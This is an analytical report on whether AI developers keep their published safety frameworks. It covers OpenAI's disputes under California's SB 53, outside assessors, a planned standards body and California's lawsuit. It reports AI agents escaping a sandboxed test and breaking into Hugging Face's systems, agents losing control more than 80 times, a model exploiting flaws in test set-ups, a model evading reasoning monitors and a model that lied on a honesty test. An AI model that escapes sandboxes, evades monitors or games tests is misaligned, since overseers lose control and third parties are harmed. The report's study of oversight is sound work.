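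Mowshowitz welcomed the four assessors but argued that the terms fell well short of Altman's pledge. Transluce itself says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seemed able to talk to staff, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI answered that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other employees. OpenAI may still keep Altman's promise, but it had not done so by the end of November.

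Even full access is of limited use if employees are afraid to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three people, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Outsiders cannot tell who is right, but one of the two, Mikita Balesni, said former colleagues had become afraid to speak up.

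None of these arrangements is a compliance review. METR could report that Anthropic had departed from its policy, because it is allowed to publish on the company's safety practices. OpenAI's assessors have narrower tasks and would probably discover a departure only by accident. But Transluce will give its unredacted findings to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which would otherwise hear mainly from executives.

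### The planned standards body

In July 2026 the heads of three leading developers each proposed a different outside judge. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Amodei wanted a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power to block a release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted an industry-funded body under federal supervision, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US stockbrokers. Altman preferred a US-led international forum.

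OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, was still only a plan in the latest reports. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight.

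李 gives the most detailed summary of the plan in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The authority would specify how developers should carry out their voluntary safety commitments, set rules for reporting incidents, and accredit auditors. The companies had not decided whether it would test models itself or who would have to join. They did not expect to include Meta at first, and Mark Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards, as ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports.

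The comparison with FINRA makes the plan look stronger than it is. US brokers who deal with the public must belong to FINRA, which can fine or expel them, and a federal agency supervises it. A voluntary body could also expel a developer, but the developer could keep releasing models. The body could still help by defining terms such as "novice" before a dispute, and by accrediting auditors whom the developers do not choose.

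Governments may create bodies with stronger powers to judge AI developers. The European Commission already has powers to investigate. Australia announced in November 2026 that it would legislate for a regulator and require developers to allow independent evaluations, although it had not published a bill.

### What happened when firms stopped choosing their auditors

The best evidence on who should appoint an auditor comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required highly polluting plants to have an outside firm measure their emissions each year and report to the regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported violations risked losing the client.

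*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with the regulator and 473 plants. For about half the plants, chosen at random, the researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each plant and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated some of the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

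Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for one kind of particle pollution, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. Firms that audited plants under both systems in the same period were more honest under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from better auditors joining the new system.

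Plants under the new system also had more reason to clean up, because they could no longer count on a false report. They reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, a modest improvement that came mostly from the worst polluters.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not prove that independent payment would be enough without the repeat measurements. An auditor's smoke measurements are also easier to check than an auditor's judgement about whether a developer was right to exclude two volunteers. But auditors of AI developers face the same basic incentive, because a developer can stop hiring an auditor who finds too many departures, and Illinois's audit law does not prevent this.

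Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture, a consultancy with which it already runs a joint business group, to be its first embedded evaluator. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer they assess. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, which removes one source of pressure, but OpenAI still approves Transluce's staff and decides what they see. Transluce hopes to carry out a larger assessment in 2027.

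Under a closer copy of the Gujarat system, developers would pay into a common fund, and a regulator would randomly assign auditors and pay them from it. A second team would repeat a sample of the auditors' work. The shortage of qualified evaluators would make random assignment difficult at first.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Since 2020, Meta has let an outside body, the Oversight Board, judge some of its decisions under Meta's own rules. Meta funds the board through a trust and cannot take the money back. The board decides whether Meta was right to remove or keep particular posts, and Meta must follow those rulings unless doing so would break the law. The board's wider policy recommendations do not bind Meta. The Verge Today's *Openai independent safety board stop model releases* compared the board with OpenAI's committee, whose members were all directors, and pointed out that none of the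 Oversight Board's members sat on Meta's board of directors.

The Oversight Board's best-known case was about a departure from published criteria. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, Facebook suspended Donald Trump's account indefinitely. In May the board agreed that the suspension was justified, but found that Facebook's published rules did not provide for an indefinite one. It gave the company six months to choose a penalty consistent with its rules. Facebook set the suspension at two years and published new rules for such cases.

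The case is a useful precedent because an outside body held a company to its own written rules on a matter of great public interest, and the company obeyed. But Facebook declined to answer seven of the board's 46 questions. Later that year, after the press revealed how Facebook gave prominent users' posts extra review, the board complained that the company had not been fully forthcoming about that system. The board also cannot stop Meta from changing its rules. In January 2025 Meta loosened its rules on hateful speech and ended fact-checking by outside organisations in the United States, and the board later criticised the company for acting hastily.

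A similar board for AI safety would need to rule before a release, since nobody can recall a model's weights once the developer has published them. It would also need a right to see the developer's documents, because it would start with only the developer's account of its tests, whereas the Oversight Board could read the posts it was judging.

### Whether only the developer can judge

Developers can reply that nobody else understands their models well enough to judge them, and that giving outsiders access endangers trade secrets and security. The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule, in *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa* (2012), gives this kind of argument some support. He points out that legal systems often let institutions judge their own cause, as when legislators set their own pay, because an impartial judge may be less informed or may not exist.

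The reply is strongest for difficult scientific questions. Few people outside the leading companies have the expertise to decide whether a model is hiding its abilities during a test. But much of a compliance review is simpler. An experienced auditor with no knowledge of biology could establish whether the developer ran the required test before the release, whether the exclusion rule existed beforehand, and who signed the decision. The auditor could then refer the remaining scientific questions to specialists.

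The developer relies on knowing more than outsiders, but it also controls much of that gap. If outsiders know too little because they have seen only the final model, the company can show them more. Anthropic says that by admitting METR it aims to close the gap between evaluators' understanding and its own, and compares the arrangement with bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* also describes outside assessment as a protection against "self-confirmation".

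The concern about secrets is more serious, since an evaluator who moved between rivals could take valuable knowledge along. According to Reuters, the companies and evaluators have discussed having staff watch embedded teams and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once. Both measures would protect secrets without letting the company decide what a report concludes. But observers could discourage employees from speaking freely, and a ban on working for two developers at once would further limit the already small supply of evaluators.

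A developer has to make the first judgement, because it must decide each day whether to continue training or release a model. An outside judge can check that decision afterwards, or before the developer acts on it if a mistake would be irreversible. If the developer refuses access to the records, readers have no good reason to accept its claim that it complied.

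## Disputed cases: OpenAI's releases and the July 2026 attack

In February, July and September 2026, critics accused OpenAI of departing from its own safety frameworks, and in November California sued the company. No court or auditor has decided any of these disputes, so outsiders have to judge them mainly from what OpenAI published. Those texts are stricter than OpenAI claimed in the dispute over its model GPT-5.3-Codex, but looser than its critics claimed in the dispute over risk tiers.

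### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing safeguards

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as High for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. Five days later, Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, had accused the company of releasing the model without safeguards the framework required. If the accusation is correct, OpenAI might also have broken California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own frameworks.

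In the framework's table of requirements, the last column for High cyber capability requires safeguards "against misalignment" that meet OpenAI's High standard "for large-scale internal deployment". The requirement therefore concerns OpenAI's own use of the model, not its sale to customers. A misaligned model pursues aims that its developer did not intend, for example by deceiving staff or sabotaging research.

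OpenAI did not claim to have met this standard. Its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says that the company checked employees' use of the model only after the fact, which would not be "adequate for a Safeguards Report for internal deployment risks". OpenAI argued instead that the requirement did not apply. A note in the card says that OpenAI had "recently realized" the wording was "ambiguous". It had meant to require these safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. An OpenAI spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not shown this ability in proxy tests, and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

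The framework uses the words "in conjunction with" in the column that describes risks, not the one that lists safeguards. In the risk column, OpenAI warns that a model that has long-range autonomy and can also bypass technical controls might leave OpenAI unable to track any other risk. OpenAI's best argument is that the safeguards column is headed "risk-specific", so each safeguard applies to the risk beside it. The only misalignment risk in the risk column involves autonomy.

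Other parts of the framework support the Midas Project's reading. The safeguard already has one condition, large-scale internal deployment, so OpenAI could easily have added autonomy as a second. The requirement also refers to an appendix that lists ways to satisfy it, one of which is to show that the model lacks autonomous capability. That option would be almost useless if the requirement covered only models with long-range autonomy.

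A second table supports the critics less than the first does. Its entry for long-range autonomy calls for a misalignment report on any model with High capabilities, but OpenAI lists this as a "potential response" to long-range autonomy, so it may apply only to models with that capability. The critics' reading would also mean that OpenAI owed a report on every earlier model it treated as High for biology.

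On balance, the Midas Project has the better reading. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI safety advocacy group Encode, wrote that the text "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Gallagher's article for the Midas Project, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, notes that Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion.

The two readings place the burden of proof differently. On the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI needed further safeguards unless it could show that the model lacked autonomy, whereas on OpenAI's reading, they are due only once somebody has shown that the model has it. This matters because OpenAI admits in the system card that it had no robust tests for long-range autonomy.

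The available evidence was mixed. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 simulated attacks on computer networks, which OpenAI took as a sign of "improved long-horizon autonomy". US government testers saw it produce new results after tens of hours of work. But it failed two scenarios that involved evading defences or taking over network infrastructure, and the simulated networks had no defenders trying to stop it. Irregular, a security company, also gave it a harder test of multi-stage attacks, and it solved none of the challenges.

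OpenAI also treated two similar uncertainties differently. It did not know whether the model had High cyber capability, so it assumed as a precaution that the model did. It could not reliably measure the model's long-range autonomy, but assumed that the model lacked it. The two abilities overlap. A model can qualify as High in cyber capability by automating a cyberattack from start to finish, and OpenAI gives a cyberattack as its example of what long-range autonomy makes possible.

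OpenAI's published answer did not rely on the argument that the company had never established that the model was High. OpenAI could have cited the card, where it wrote that it lacked "definitive evidence". But it also wrote there that it was activating "the associated safeguards", and Fortune reported that Sam Altman had posted that this was "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity".

The meaning of the Preparedness Framework is clearer than whether it was binding. It began as a voluntary document, and OpenAI did not publish the Frontier Governance Framework, its designated framework under SB 53, until May. But SB 53 had required a framework since January, and the Preparedness Framework was the obvious candidate. OpenAI told Nolan that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". In that answer, it disputed the critics' reading of the framework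 but did not dispute that the framework was binding.

OpenAI published its narrower reading on the day of the release, before the accusation. However, the requirement applied to large-scale use inside the company, which may have started earlier. Courts disregard reasons that a public body thinks of after its decision. That rule does not cover OpenAI's internal decisions, but an investigator could still ask whether the Safety Advisory Group had adopted the narrow reading before employees began using the model widely. OpenAI promises in the framework to document the group's decisions and reasoning, so there should be a record.

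The Midas Project also argued, fairly, that OpenAI should have clarified its rules before the release. A one-sentence amendment would have been enough, and the dispute would then have been about whether the new rule was wise. Tyler Johnston, the group's founder, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because SB 53 lets developers choose and change their own plans.

The Attorney General's office declined to confirm or deny that it was investigating.

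### Whether the models in the July attack were Critical

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models escaped from a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents.

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that the agents were its own. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it had just released and treated as High for cybersecurity, and on a more capable, unreleased model. Several AI safety experts thought at least one of the models had reached Critical, the level at which the Preparedness Framework calls for a halt to development. Nolan (2026) collected their arguments in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has ...*.

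A model meets the definition of Critical if it can do either of two things. The first is to find and build, without human help, working "zero-day exploits of all severity levels" that succeed against "many hardened real-world critical systems". (A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the people responsible for the software do not yet know about.) The second is to devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a general goal.

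The attack is weak evidence that the models met the first part of the definition. It shows what they did to a small number of systems, not "many", and Johnston doubted whether the flaws they used covered "all severity levels". An attack that gave them control of a computer's whole operating system might be necessary to show that they met it.

The second part is a better basis for the accusation, because one attack can satisfy it. Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face, so they had only a general goal. It is unclear whether Hugging Face was a "hardened" target or whether the strategy was "novel", and OpenAI defines neither word. A company that hosts AI models for much of the industry presumably takes security seriously, but that does not make it as hard to attack as a bank or a military network.

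OpenAI could not defend itself by saying that it had removed the models' usual refusals for the test. Under the framework, it measures capability with a version of the model that rarely refuses, to find out what an attacker could get out of it. A better argument might be that hundreds of agents working together achieved something that a single agent could not. But the definition concerns what a model can do with tools, and each agent was a copy of one of two models.

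Nolan asked OpenAI whether the models met the definition. A spokesperson called the attack "an unprecedented incident" and described a review with outside advisers, overseen by the board's Safety and Security Committee, but did not address the rating. It was reasonable not to announce a rating within days of such an attack. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, said that if this was not Critical, OpenAI needed to "say much more" about how the threshold works.

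The framework sets no deadline for OpenAI to decide whether a model is Critical. But the requirement for safeguards depends on what a model can do, not on when OpenAI announces it. OpenAI also wrote that models "forecasted to reach" Critical need additional safeguards during development. The attack gave OpenAI a strong reason to forecast that its models would reach Critical, even if it did not prove that they already had.

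Johnston also argued, without relying on the Critical definition, that misalignment safeguards were due even on OpenAI's own reading of the framework. In February, OpenAI had said that a High model needs these safeguards only if it also has long-range autonomy. In July, agents running on its models acted for days without human direction. Johnston asked where the safeguards were. OpenAI could reply that a test is not "large-scale internal deployment", a phrase the framework does not define. That reply would be weak if employees were also using the same models widely in their everyday work.

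#### What OpenAI paused

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached Critical. *OpenAI's Own AI Governance Framework Just Paused a Model It Hasn't Released* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet upgraded security requirements and moved the model into isolated testing. On 18 August OpenAI said it had also paused, for two weeks, the training that prepares its latest models for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August. On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical, and two days later it began releasing the model. Later that month, after another incident, it said it would pause all other training of its most capable models.

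The pause of 7 August did not halt all development, because work on Astra that met the new requirements could continue. The pause may still have complied with the framework, since the company could argue that its upgraded requirements were the safeguards it had to specify before ending a halt.

Outsiders cannot check this argument against the framework's text, because its appendix on safeguards describes what OpenAI expects at High but contains no standard for Critical. OpenAI therefore had to write that standard while deciding whether its work could continue under it. The earlier update it had planned would have avoided this.

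If the models in the July attack had already reached Critical, OpenAI should have begun the halt more than three weeks before 7 August, unless it had specified adequate safeguards by then. Its conclusion about Astra does not settle whether the July models had reached Critical, because the company was assessing Astra's abilities in August, not those of the July models at the time of the attack.

Any departure from the halt rule would be hard to punish, because by July the document OpenAI had designated under SB 53 was the Frontier Governance Framework, which has no such rule.

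### The risk tiers that OpenAI did not publish

The Midas Project's accusation in September concerned the designated document itself. In *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, Forlini (2026) reports the group's claim that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times, with the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework describes tiers of risk numbered from one to three. OpenAI had not published a tier for any of these models in any category, and the Midas Project objected in particular to the lack of a published assessment of "loss of control", the risk that people can no longer direct a model or shut it down.

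OpenAI writes in the framework that it estimates risks "where appropriate and practicable using risk tiers". Forlini describes a stronger commitment, writing that OpenAI will assign each new model a tier in four categories. OpenAI sets out no tiers for one of those categories, harmful manipulation. It describes most of the loss-of-control tiers as "exploratory" and warns that they may change substantially. It also promises to publish "details" of its assessments with each new model, in a system card or "other reporting", but those details need not include a number.

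The missing numbers matter little for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons, because Tier 2 has almost the same definition there as High in the Preparedness Framework, and Tier 3 almost the same as Critical. A reader who knows that OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity can work out that it belongs in Tier 3.

Loss of control is different because the Preparedness Framework has an equivalent rating for only one part of it, AI self-improvement. OpenAI also uses firmer language here than it does about tiers in general. The Frontier Governance Framework states that OpenAI currently estimates "the severity and probability of harm" for loss of control, with no exception for cases where this is impracticable. Together with the promise to publish details, this seems to commit the company to telling the public something about that estimate when it releases a model.

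In its safety overview of Astra, OpenAI reported that the model could evade the systems that monitor its written reasoning, mostly in tests that instructed it to do so. It also reported that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. The overview could count as "other reporting", but it leaves open whether Astra can "reliably" evade detection, including monitoring of its reasoning, which is one of the criteria for Tier 2 for loss of control. OpenAI would have answered that question by publishing Astra's tier.

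OpenAI told Forlini that it was "confident" it complied with SB 53, that it shared its findings in system cards, and that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. This response answers a complaint that OpenAI had not assessed the models at all, but it does not explain why the company published a set of tiers in May and then omitted them from its reports on three releases.

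The accusation about tier numbers is therefore weak, but the one about loss of control is stronger. Whatever the framework contains, SB 53 requires OpenAI to summarise its catastrophic risk assessments for each new model, including the risk of losing control of it. The Attorney General could ask to see the estimates for the three releases. OpenAI did not follow its framework if it never made them, but if it made them and published too little, the dispute is about what "details" means. At SB 53's maximum penalty, three violations would cost the company $3 million.

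### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company it oversees, in San Francisco Superior Court. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and endangered the public by testing dangerous models without proper oversight. No court has ruled on these allegations, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

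The caption of the complaint cites two laws, the Unfair Competition Law and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisances, which are things that harm a whole community or a considerable number of people. Neither the caption nor the introduction mentions SB 53, and press accounts describe only two claims. The state may still rely on a breach of SB 53 to prove an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law. The paragraphs that set out the unfair competition claim, and any amended complaint, would show whether it is doing so.

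#### Which policies the state means

The state alleges in its fourth paragraph that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", but the introduction does not identify them. Which policies they are matters because the public can rely only on policies it knows about. Violating a confidential testing manual would not in itself mislead anyone, though it could prove that a public statement about careful testing was false.

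The state could use OpenAI's own published statements in its case. Two months before the attack, OpenAI wrote in its Frontier Governance Framework that "environments are continuously monitored" and that "Model execution is sandboxed, with restricted egress by default". A sandbox is a closed environment for running software, and egress means outgoing connections. The state alleges that the test environment was "flawed and exploitable", and that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped it. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days later.

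OpenAI could answer that both sentences were true. It had a sandbox, which the agents defeated, and a company can monitor a system continuously and still miss something. The sentences also come from a section about protecting models from theft, so a court might not read them as promises about safe testing. The state's case would be much stronger if internal records showed that nobody was monitoring the tests, or that OpenAI knew agents had already escaped and kept making the statements.

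The nuisance claim does not depend on any published criteria. The state argues that the danger unsafe testing poses to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs the testing's social value. A company with no safety policy could face the same claim, so breaking a policy would only be evidence of carelessness.

#### Whether OpenAI should have expected the attack

The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI has called it unprecedented. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the company also called it a "warning shot". The attack could be both foreseeable and unprecedented, since a company can foresee an event that has never happened before.

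The GPT-5.3-Codex system card, published five months before the attack, gives the state some support. OpenAI reported that the model had found unintended weaknesses in the set-up of two cyber tests and used them to succeed. After OpenAI fixed one of them, the model kept trying similar things. So the company knew its models would look for faults in a test environment. But these incidents stayed inside the environment, and OpenAI itself disclosed them. They do not show that anyone expected hundreds of agents to attack another company.

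The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, as saying that the case "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He added that since the attack the company had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. The first point is relevant to whether the state is treating OpenAI fairly, and Anthropic's models have also broken into other organisations' systems. But it is not a defence to a claim that OpenAI's own statements were false. The improvements since July could affect what a court orders, but they are little evidence of what OpenAI was doing before the attack.

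The two sides also disagree about how open the company has been. The state alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively and will continue to. The complaint also states that OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, a figure OpenAI itself gave to a regulator. These incidents varied in kind and were not 80 attacks on other companies. Other developers will notice that the disclosure was used in a lawsuit, which strengthens the case for protecting companies that promptly report unintentional departures.

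#### What the state could win

The state wants court orders changing how OpenAI tests its models, and it wants the company to give up profits from the alleged misconduct. SB 53's penalty section provides for neither. The state also wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. If a court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, the two named defendants would owe a combined $400,000. If it counted misled customers instead, as the California Supreme Court did in the encyclopaedia case, 100,000 customers would bring the total to $500 million. The state would first have to prove that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive them.

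A victory for the state would not necessarily establish that OpenAI had departed from its safety framework, because a judge could find that the company's testing was a public nuisance without interpreting the framework. If the parties settle, as companies usually do in deception cases, OpenAI might accept new duties without anyone deciding whether it had followed the framework.

### Google and xAI

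Before SB 53, a developer that published a safety report late risked little except criticism. Google opened its model Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 but did not publish a model card, a short report on the model and its tests, until about three weeks later. In 2023 it had promised the US government that it would publish reports on significant new models. Google said that the March version was experimental and that the card would come when the model was generally available. Critics replied that anyone could already use it. No regulator was responsible for settling the dispute, and once the card appeared in April there was little practical reason to settle it. A large developer in California must now publish its report with the model, so a similar delay could lead to a penalty unless the developer showed that it had not really released the model before the report came out.

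The new law has not ended such disputes. In February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The updated version scored 84.6% on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. In its framework, Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". Gallagher reports that Google first told the Midas Project that its evaluations of the older model applied to the update, and later that it had carried out additional ones. If Google did carry them out, it kept its promise to evaluate, and the remaining complaint is that it did not publish the results.

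A numerical threshold does not prevent disputes either. In August 2025 xAI said it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. According to Gallagher, xAI released a coding model a week later that lied 71.9% of the time. The company answered that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. Nobody disputed the number, only whether the rule covered that model. If the published rule made no exception for coding models, the release was a departure.

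### What each dispute leaves open

| | What status does the text have? | What did it require? | Was there a departure? | Were the reasons adequate? | Who may decide? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Open: the Preparedness Framework was probably OpenAI's SB 53 framework in February, but OpenAI had not yet published a separate one | Disputed, though the Midas Project has the better reading | Likely if employees used the model on a large scale; OpenAI's records would show this | Open: when did OpenAI adopt its narrow reading? | The Attorney General could sue under SB 53, and has not said whether he is investigating |
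| The July attack and the Critical level | Voluntary; open whether the halt rule has any legal force | Open: OpenAI defines neither "hardened" nor "novel", and has no written Critical standard | Open: did the July models meet the definition, and what work continued? | Open: why did OpenAI pause only some of its work on 7 August? | OpenAI, unless a court treats the halt rule as part of its SB 53 framework |
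| Risk tiers | Settled: this is OpenAI's designated SB 53 framework | Probably no tier numbers; open how much detail on loss of control | Open: did OpenAI estimate loss of control for each release? | OpenAI has not explained why it left out the tiers | The Attorney General could sue under SB 53 |
| California's lawsuit | Open: which policies does the state mean, and had OpenAI published them? | Open until the state identifies them | Alleged, and untested in court | Less important, because neither claim depends on a duty to explain | San Francisco Superior Court, unless the parties settle |
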